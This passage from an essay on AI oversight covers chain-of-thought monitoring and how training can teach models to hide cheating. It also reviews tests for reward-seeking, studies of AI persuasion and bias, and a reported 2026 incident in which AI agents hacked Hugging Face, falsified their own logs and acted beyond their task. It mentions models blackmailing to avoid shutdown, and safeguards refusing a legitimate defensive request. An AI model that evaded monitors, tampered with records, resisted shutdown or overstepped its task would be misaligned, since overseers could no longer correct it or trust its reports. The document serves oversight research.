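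Developers may also be able to recover a warning signal after losing it. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's answer. This stage doesn't use a monitor, so there is none for the model to fool. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing in different ways, one of them through training against a monitor, and it helped in every case. The training gives people a better chance of noticing when a model cheats, but it doesn't stop the cheating.

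There was also reason to think that models could not easily hide their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, found that leading reasoning models had little deliberate control over what they wrote in their chains of thought. But Cheng has since pointed out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark to measure it did not yet exist. In its November study, OpenAI expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. Some models may also write out less of their reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports safety researchers' view that OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text.

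*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), written by researchers from several laboratories, called reading a model's reasoning an imperfect but valuable way to spot an intention to misbehave, and asked developers to consider how their decisions might damage it. OpenAI and Google both avoid grading what models write in their reasoning, because a model could learn to omit the incriminating parts. But this policy gives only partial protection. Redwood Research notes that rewards for the final answer can also affect the reasoning, even when the grader never sees it.

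### What would a developer have to measure?

A developer needs measurements that come out differently in the two cases. None of those below settles the question alone.

| Measurement after the repair | If the cause has gone | If only the signs have gone |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating, counted from what the model did | Falls | Stays level or rises |
| Share of remaining cheats that the model mentions | About the same | Falls |
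| Difference between watched and unwatched behaviour | Small | Often large |
| Internal signals that accompany cheating | Fade | Persist |
| Effect of changing what the model thinks the grader wants | Small | Often large |

Measuring how often a model cheats requires evidence that was not used to train it. Zhou and Tao ran the model's programs on hidden tests, so programs that had only memorised the visible answers failed. Checking is harder for work such as legal advice, where people may not know the right answer. The tests also have to cover new situations. A year after experiments in which models blackmailed people to avoid being shut down, Lynch and colleagues described four more kinds of failure in new scenarios. A company that only repeated the blackmail test would have missed them.

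*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, proposes three kinds of test that a developer could use to check whether a model's reasoning still reveals what the model does. Someone also has to look for particular admissions that the model made before the repair, because an average can hide the loss of a rare one. Internal signals offer a separate check. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire found a clear signal that accompanies cheating and built probes to detect it. But models can learn to evade probes too, so Cotra's advice to keep detection separate from training also applies here.

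*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Apollo and OpenAI, provides the most direct test of motive. The researchers train two copies of a model on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. One copy learns that the grader prefers a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite, while the other copy learns the reverse. If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in favour of the grader's preference.

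They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training, and the gap tended to grow. In honesty tests, the later version's willingness to keep a promise depended much more on whether it thought the grader rewarded honesty. When they checked the method on a model that Redwood had trained to cheat, the gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) could not reproduce the growth in an open model, Olmo 3, so the growth may depend on the model or the training.

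A large gap suggests that a model's good behaviour depends on what it expects to be rewarded. It doesn't show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or is deliberately hiding another aim to protect it. A developer could learn more by tracking the fault throughout the repair. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and applies it to training against scheming.

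Ruling out a rare fault also takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves less than once in 1,000 tasks, a developer needs about 3,000 tasks in a row without misbehaviour. If the model recognises 90% of the tasks as tests and behaves well on those, the number rises to about 30,000. A company can run that many short programming problems in a day, but it can't run that many projects that each last several weeks.

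## Could AI advice change what officials and the public decide?

Somebody in a company or a government has to decide whether a repaired model's test results are good enough to put it back to work, and that person may well ask an AI for advice. Takeover scenarios often treat the danger in this as one thing, but it combines three claims:

- AI can talk people out of a view they already hold.
- People defer to AI on questions where they can't check its answer.
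- People who depend on an AI resist losing it.

Any of these can be true without the others. A minister with no opinion about an incident can adopt an AI's opinion without changing her mind. A budget office could check every figure a model gives it and still be unable to produce a budget without the model.

### What AI 2027 assumes

The "Superpersuasion" appendix to *AI 2027* leaves open whether a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything, and the plot doesn't rely on that ability. Agent-5, the scenario's AI, does ordinary office politics and lobbying, but much better and faster than people do, and its advice is better than anyone else's. Many important people already believe it is trustworthy, so it only has to supply arguments for what they think. They also have other things to worry about, such as voters, jobs and China.

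According to the appendix, the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This makes the story easier to believe, but it also means skill can't be the main thing AI adds. I think the more important difference is access. A lobbyist has to ask for a meeting, while Agent-5 talks to senior officials for hours a day and helps them with everything else they do.

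Agent-5 also gains influence over the government without persuading anybody. Officials who use it outperform rivals who refuse to. Over time, such a government would fill up with people who rely on AI, even if no individual came to trust it more.

### Can a chatbot change someone's mind?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, tested whether conversations with AI models change political opinions, using almost 77,000 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The most persuasive unmodified model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by almost 12 points compared with a control group.

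The models persuaded people mostly with facts, or with claims that looked like facts. Models told to supply plenty of evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to persuade. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, but two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently.

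Models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When GPT-4o was told to focus on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system built for maximum persuasion would move opinion by about 16 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. But the inaccurate claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling a model to invent information didn't make it more convincing. Models were more persuasive when they made more claims. An AI adviser could therefore use many true claims to persuade an official to discount a warning, and the official would find nothing false even after checking them all.

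People's choice between presidential candidates was harder to change. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and around a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. More than 2,000 people took part in the American election experiment. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. The shift was small, but larger than political advertising usually achieves.

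AI is more persuasive in writing than skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34% across the groups who talked to human persuaders.

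The AI kept its advantage after the debaters it had beaten were coached against it, but lost it when it had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Under that limit, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Listeners could hardly tell when claims were false. Whether they thought the other side had made things up had almost no relation to the share of claims that were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could use persuasion on the people auditing it.

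Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could get people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The methods that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

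This result fits the committee in *AI 2027* better than the opinion studies do, because the committee's members had already decided to continue and Agent-5 only had to encourage them. But signing a petition has much lower stakes than deciding whether to shut down a company's best model.

### How long does the effect last?

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) found that talking to a chatbot for five minutes made Democrats feel noticeably warmer towards Republicans, but most of that effect was gone a week later.

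| Study | Time until the follow-up | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* | 1 week | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 (GPT-4o) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues | More than a month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 (expert persuaders) | 5–10 months | 14% |

The studies measured different things, so the table's rows can't be read as one steady decline. In the last row, AI's effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4 points and was no longer detectable.

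These figures all come from one or a few short conversations. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) also found that the effects of a single conversation wore off, and suggests that lasting change may need repeated conversations. Researchers have begun to collect data on these. In *Talk2AI* (2026), 770 Italian adults discussed the same topic with a model once a week for four weeks.

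Repeated conversations could have a larger effect than a single one. Suppose that each monthly conversation moves someone by 10 points and that 40% of the accumulated effect lasts until the next one. The total just after each conversation would be 10 points, then 14, then 15.6, and would level off at about 17. From then on, it would fall to about 7 before each new conversation. These numbers are invented, and real people might tire of the arguments or come to trust the AI more.

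### From a volunteer to a minister

Officials who take AI advice for months have protections that study volunteers lack. They usually know more about the subject and have more to lose from a mistake. They can also ask their staff, a political opponent or a rival company's AI, and colleagues can compare what the AI told each of them. But knowledge helped only modestly in the contest with human persuaders, where AI's advantage was 7.0 points among less informed people and 5.4 points among better informed ones.

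Other differences favour the AI. The volunteers in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), whereas an AI adviser presents itself as neutral. If it has given good advice on hundreds of routine matters, an official can reasonably believe it about an unusual one. It can also influence which questions reach the official, an effect that a test of opinions about a fixed statement can't measure.

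The fading of an AI's influence also offers less protection when a decision is urgent. An official who reads an AI's briefing in the morning and votes that afternoon acts while the briefing's effect is strongest.

Small effects can also matter in a divided group. Suppose each of nine officials independently has a 50% chance of voting to suspend a model, so the chance of a majority for suspension is 50%. If an AI's advice lowers each official's chance to 45%, the chance of a majority falls to about 38%. These probabilities are invented, and a five-point change in an opinion rating might not change an official's chance of voting for suspension by five points.

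Public opinion usually forms more slowly, so an AI would have to keep people interested. In the 2025 experiments, the most effective conversations were long and full of information, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have them outside a paid study. I find the experiments more worrying for a small committee than for a whole electorate.

### Do people defer to AI they can't check?

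In an experiment published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from either an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended to trust it slightly too little. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this overconfidence levelled off among people who knew more. A short training course could therefore lead officials to trust AI too much if it taught them just enough to feel confident.

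Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc had found, in three Dutch experiments published in 2023, that participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's. The last experiment involved 1,345 civil servants. Both teams studied simple tools that gave a recommendation, whereas a chatbot can also answer objections. The Dutch result suggests that people don't obey a computer just because it is a computer, but officials also follow human experts whose work they can't check.

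There is also evidence from everyday use. *Who's in Charge?*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025 to find those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements or take over personal decisions. It found the potential for severe distortion of beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. That is rare, but at the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

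Some users asked the AI for permission to do everyday things or told it that it knew better than they did. Others sent messages the AI had written for them and later regretted sending them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with about 5% of those about society and culture and less than 1% of those about software.

The AI distorted people's beliefs mostly by agreeing with them. When some users thought they were victims of a conspiracy, it told them that the evidence confirmed it. This unintended influence could push the response to an incident in either direction. An official who thought the incident was trivial would become more complacent, while one who suspected a plot would become more alarmed. The two might then find it harder to agree, even though the AI favored neither view.

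Users also gave these conversations higher approval ratings than average, so training models on user approval could make the problem worse. *Who's in Charge?* found that even a system trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes rated the more disempowering reply higher.

The study covers consumers, often in personal difficulty, not officials at work. It usually had no record of what people did after a conversation. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, which is probably an underestimate. According to the study, deference can also be sensible, as when a patient follows a good doctor's advice.

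Political leaders already ask AI for advice. In August 2025, Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion. Earlier that year, *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, who had asked why small British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. Members of the House of Commons also appear to use AI to help write their speeches. None of this shows that an AI's answer changed a decision, but Kyle's question was about AI policy, so it matters whether models answer such questions fairly.

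### Would people give up an AI they depend on?

This claim has the weakest evidence. Some users in *Who's in Charge?* said they couldn't get through the day without the AI, and severe dependence appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. But the researchers saw only single conversations, so they couldn't test what happened when someone lost access.

OpenAI accidentally ran something like that test in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they were attached to the old model's personality, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. The reversal didn't depend on the model urging users to protest. But OpenAI had no urgent safety reason to withdraw GPT-4o, and people might react differently if they knew a model was dangerous.

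Governments can depend on a model in a more practical way, because replacing it takes time. In February 2026, after a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's models, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them but gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 succeeds Agent-4 after about two months, so a six-month phase-out would be far too slow.

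This kind of dependence doesn't require anyone to trust the AI's judgement. An ordinary remedy is to keep a second supplier and rehearse working without the first, but companies and agencies are unlikely to do this if the rehearsal slows them down in a race.

### Do models lean on questions about AI?

Training could bias an AI adviser's advice even if the AI had no plan to mislead anyone. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models treat the companies that made them leniently. They asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories and had other models score how favourable the answers were. They then compared each company's models with the rest, allowing for differences in how bad the stories were.

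Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI played down their own company's controversies. On a scale where 1 means total loyalty, the effect ranged from about 0.15 for xAI to 0.04 for OpenAI. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no such bias. The effects are so small that they show up only across many answers. At the four affected companies, the newest models were the least biased, perhaps because the companies have improved them or because newer models are better at recognising a test.

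Two Claude models sometimes answered that bad news about Anthropic might be fabricated, because it concerned events after their training data ended. Finke and Casper found at least 23 such answers. Any new incident would also come after a model's training data ended, so a minister who pasted a report of yesterday's accident into such a model might get an answer questioning whether it had happened. A model that could search the news would have less reason to raise that doubt.

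Models may also give biased advice without disclosing the bias. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, and varied only which company the user was considering investing in. Claude models gave lower odds of a burst when that company was Anthropic. Their answers often mentioned a conflict of interest, but rarely disclosed that it had affected the estimate. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google.

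In another test, the user had to choose between an interesting job and a better-paid one, and asked for relevant research. One well-known paper argues that people can reshape a dull job into a better one. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the new offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. The paper is real, so a user who checked the reference would have found nothing wrong with it. Many of the effects were small. Betley and colleagues also developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results don't fairly rank the companies.

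Language models may have a broader bias in favour of AI itself. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for advice about investments, studies, careers and new businesses. AI appeared in about 75% of the models' lists of recommendations and usually came first.

That could have been good advice, so they also compared the models' salary estimates with official records. The models overestimated salaries by 11% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched jobs, and all 11 models overestimated more for the AI jobs. Changing only the job title to one related to AI raised the estimate by about 10%.

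None of these experiments tested AI advice on whether a government should suspend a model after an accident. A model that overrates AI salaries could still describe an accident fairly. But the results are a reason not to assume that an AI is neutral about AI. Officials can correct for a model's loyalty to one company by asking a competitor's model, which has no reason to share that loyalty, but this won't correct for a bias in favour of AI if every model has it.

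### Why one adviser can mislead everyone at once

Different people have different biases, but as Finke and Casper point out, every copy of an AI has the same ones. If the finance, defence and health ministries all consult the same model, all three may overlook the same risk. Each ministry may then take the others' agreement as confirmation, even though all three relied on the same model.

Suppose each of nine officials follows an adviser that has a 20% chance of being wrong about an incident. If the advisers err independently, the chance that at least five officials get bad advice is about 2%. If the officials share one model that gives them all the same answer, the chance is 20%. On average, the same number of officials get bad advice in both cases, but when a shared adviser is wrong, all nine do.

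Checking the advice also helps less when officials share a model. Suppose each official independently catches half of the bad advice. With separate advisers, the chance that a majority is misled falls from 2% to about 0.1%. With a shared model, it falls only from 20% to 10%. Both cases are extreme, since the same model can give different answers to differently worded questions, and human advisers often read the same newspapers. The true figure would lie in between.

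Researchers can test a shared model thoroughly before anyone uses it, and a company that finds an error can correct it everywhere at once. But an update can also spread a new error just as widely, and officials might not notice if they have no other adviser for comparison.

### The sceptics' case

A sceptic can accept the results of these experiments and still doubt that AI advice would spoil the response to a serious incident. The effects on opinion are modest, they fade, and researchers measured them on people paid for their attention. Officials have competing sources of advice, and Buterin expects people to have loyal AI systems that help them resist persuasion. An incident would also give everyone a reason to trust AI less.

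The Dutch experiments offer some support for this last point. In the second, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, but the civil servants in the third did not. The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to investigate parents for benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert. If so, a public failure can make officials more careful when care matters most.

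I think the sceptics are largely right about mass opinion, at least for current systems. Their case is weaker for a few officials who have to decide quickly. Officials may distrust only the model that failed and go on consulting a closely related one. Distrust may also lead them to ignore an honest AI that tells them the danger is real. Knowing that a text came from an AI doesn't help much either, since research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

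Competing advice protects officials only when the advisers make different mistakes or have different interests. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Each side's preparations then make the other side's adviser look right. A general who heard both advisers would be more convinced of the threat than one who heard only the first.

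Officials can remove some biases by changing the information they give the AI. Betley and colleagues had coding agents choose the best of several answers, which the same model had written but which were labelled as coming from different models. The agents preferred answers labelled with the names of more capable models and, in some cases, of models from their own company. An instruction to be fair corrected the bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. When the researchers told the agents to load only the questions and answers, without the names, both became unbiased.

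An official could test an AI's advice on an incident report by deleting the names of the company and the model before asking for advice, then asking again in a new conversation with a competitor's name in their place. If the advice consistently changed over several attempts, the official would know not to rely on it. This method wouldn't reveal a bias in favour of AI in general, and it would fail if the AI giving the advice recognised the incident from the remaining details.

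## Would the response fail without any AI influence?

Biased advice from an AI matters only if the people who hear it would otherwise have decided differently. In most takeover stories an AI interferes and the response fails, but that doesn't show that the interference caused the failure. A rough test is to remove all of the AI's influence on people's response, keep the rest of the story the same, and see whether the ending changes.

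Suppose a response would fail 60% of the time without AI influence and 90% of the time with it. Then only 30 of every 90 failures happen because of the influence, even if an AI tried to spoil the response every time. The numbers are invented, but whenever a failure already has a good ordinary explanation, an AI's attempt to cause it may have made no difference.

### Removing the AI's influence from the stories

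In *AI 2027*, race pressure and inconclusive evidence are enough to explain the committee's 6–4 vote to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 never tries to persuade the members.

The evidence was inconclusive partly because Agent-4 behaved well in the researchers' traps. If they had caught it misbehaving, only two members would have had to change sides to reverse the result. So Agent-4 may have decided the vote after all, by keeping incriminating evidence from the researchers.

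People's failure to stop at any later chance is harder to explain without the AI. Suppose they get four more chances after the vote and, with honest information, would have a 30% chance of stopping at each one. They would miss all four about 24% of the time. If Agent-5's control of the evidence cuts their chance of stopping to 5% each time, they would miss all four about 81% of the time.

These figures are also made up, and the occasions aren't independent, because China is close behind each time and a committee that has defended a decision finds it harder to reverse. But one of the occasions is China's offer to pause, which removes much of the reason to race, and the president still refuses it. By then Agent-5 has been promising victory and supplying the proof that it is safe.

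The answer differs between the stories of gradual decline. In the slower versions of Critch's production web, people already know that the companies are dangerous but depend on them too much to shut them down, so honest information wouldn't save them. In Christiano's story, it would help for a while, because reliable alarms from auditors would let people keep correcting faults until they could no longer follow the explanations.

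When Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other, the president shuts Agent-4 down despite the tampered logs. The tampering has more effect abroad, where an ambiguous report gives foreign governments a reason to believe Agent-4's letters. With intact logs and no letters, fewer countries would probably have taken the escaped system in.

All these answers depend on how the authors expect people to behave, and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 provides some evidence about that behavior.

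### Misalignment or bad engineering?

People disagreed from the start about what the break-in had revealed. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blamed bad engineering. OpenAI built agents that could attack computer systems, put them in a poorly secured environment and didn't monitor them. It had also trained them to collaborate, which AI companies advertise as a feature. Khlaaf argues that talk of rogue agents benefits OpenAI because it makes the company look less to blame and its models more powerful. A system can run out of control without being intelligent, as the reactor at Chernobyl did.

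In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Vivek Haldar points to a more specific lapse, which is that the agents could falsify parts of the record of their own actions. Haldar would keep that record where the agents can't write to it, in a form that allows additions but no changes. The model's instructions may also have mattered. According to SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, OpenAI had prompted the model to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths".

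The best argument for misalignment is Wijk and colleagues' finding that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined in anyway. They also had instructions to use the intended method, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. Better security would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face without making them less willing to attack it, and it may stop working as they improve. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think stronger security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

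Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who worries a great deal about misalignment, warned others who share that worry against overclaiming. He suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training. If so, the incident can't show that such training fails. This is a fair point about the internal model behind most of the attack, but it is weaker for Sol, which OpenAI had presumably trained to behave before selling it to the public.

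The essayist Venkatesh Rao separates the agents' plans, their organisation and their ultimate goals. The agents clearly made their own plans and to some extent organised themselves, but nobody has shown that they invented an ultimate goal. Both sides could accept this, and both want many of the same repairs, such as better isolation and monitoring, but they disagree about whether those repairs are enough. If the problem was only bad engineering, OpenAI can secure its systems and go on training models as before, but if the training produced agents that knowingly break rules, it has to change the training too.

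Other people dismissed the incident. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described readers who called it a marketing stunt, and replied that OpenAI had lost control of its models and failed to notice for days, which would be an unlikely way to promote the company. Others said that the models had only imitated science fiction and hacker stories from their training data. Platformer replied that if training models on science fiction can make it come true, people should be more worried.

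OpenAI's admission made international headlines (The National, 2026). When the outside investigators published their much more alarming findings in late August, Axios, Platformer and PBS covered them, but some people who follow AI closely complained that big newspapers ran a short article or nothing. Editors had ordinary reasons to pass over the findings, which came more than six weeks after the attack, in a 91-page report with no new victims.

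### What companies and governments did

A week after OpenAI's admission, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described it as a request for help building the tools to slow AI down if that became necessary. The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter.

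According to the letter, nobody would slow down alone because every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to. This description of race pressure comes from people who are under it, and it closely matches the argument that wins the vote in *AI 2027*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's language.

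The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter had made Kokotajlo substantially more optimistic. Nate Soares thought it badly understated the danger and compared its authors to bridge engineers who mention only that better commutes are "not guaranteed". Some investors saw it as an attempt by the leading companies to have the government protect them from competition, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. The letter is about the automation of AI research and doesn't mention the break-in. The break-in may have won the letter support without being the reason it was written.

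OpenAI did slow down. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on August 18, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI had also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. Detectors inside the model pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which can page staff. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

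This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. OpenBrain gives up nothing comparable in the race ending of *AI 2027*. But OpenAI also expects AI models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models, so the new safeguards will increase its dependence on AI.

Apart from the break-in, OpenAI was also cautious because it couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). So a threshold that OpenAI had set in advance had some effect, although the company announced at the same time that it was rewriting the framework. It has since released Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour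 as Sol. That is encouraging, but Astra could also have become better at avoiding flags.

Governments moved more slowly. Within days of OpenAI's admission, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. On November 16, California sued OpenAI, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). A court could accept that claim without deciding whether the agents were misaligned.

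Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web (2026) pointed out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

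President Trump's position has changed several times. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Three weeks later he set up an AI task force (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November he accepted the idea of guardrails as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). His worry about China is enough to explain much of his reluctance to regulate.

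### Outsiders inside the companies

The arrival of outside assessors is the change that most directly affects future investigations. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why they are needed. Until recently, outsiders often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

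Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants the assessors to understand its systems nearly as well as the company does, and to tell the public their conclusions even when the underlying details must stay secret. It gave six METR employees equipment and office space, and kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

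METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep other developers from using it. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and listed the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, unlike the committee in *AI 2027*. They still have to take METR's word for the conclusions, though, and METR was unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

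OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that they are allowed to explain the limits of their work publicly. They will examine, among other things, whether training gives models a reason to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and cheating.

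Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of that promise. Khlaaf, who has worked on audits of nuclear plants, objects to the whole voluntary approach, in which a company picks its auditor and decides what the auditor sees. She wants AI audits to be compulsory and completely independent, as audits are in aviation and finance. Apollo Research is much more hopeful, but it warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the assessments may achieve little if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

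Even so, these assessors are in place before the next incident. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the outside experts arrive only after the vote, and in the race ending they never arrive.

### Did AI systems influence any of this?

There is no public evidence that an AI deliberately steered these reactions. Nobody has reported a model lobbying an official, planting a news story or persuading OpenAI to resume training. The agents involved in the break-in did very little reasoning about people.

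AI did affect the response in one documented way that did not involve scheming. When Hugging Face asked leading American models to help it deal with the attack, they refused because their safeguards misclassified the request as hacking. The company turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Astral Codex Ten recounts that GLM-5.2 explained some of the technical details but did not identify the attacker. OpenAI later worked out that its own agents were responsible. Some admirers nevertheless described GLM-5.2's role as heroic.

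The refusals also changed the political argument. Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open AI tools for defence, partly out of frustration at what had happened to Hugging Face. According to Platformer, the Trump administration had required the limits on hacking help as a condition of releasing the models. The influence was unintended and came from a rule that people had made for good reasons.

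The investigation may have introduced some AI influence. Sol tended to adopt the attackers' point of view, and Rao points out that journalists and commentators then built on a report that Sol had helped to produce. Rao published his own essay in a section of his newsletter that he labels AI-assisted. Another blogger asked a Claude model about the press coverage and disagreed with its answer that newspapers were treating the story as major.

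The lack of further evidence is only slightly reassuring, because nobody seems to have looked for it. A senator's aide who asks a chatbot to summarise a 91-page report leaves no public record, and a slight slant in the summary would be hard to detect afterwards. Researchers could give several models the same documents, ask each for a briefing and compare what the briefings leave out. Until someone does this, we can say only that the known reactions have ordinary explanations: fear of competitors, worry about legal and public pressure, commercial interest, and sincere disagreement about what happened.

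The response so far is partial. OpenAI paused and paid for more monitoring, outsiders gained access, and a state went to court. But most of the changes are voluntary, and Astra is on the market. If the next incident goes badly, people could be the cause without any help from a misaligned AI.

### Do repeated alarms dull people?

In *AI 2027*, people ignore the warnings about Agent-5 partly because earlier warnings about AI came to nothing. Disaster planners have long feared that false alarms make people complacent, but research on whether they do is mixed.

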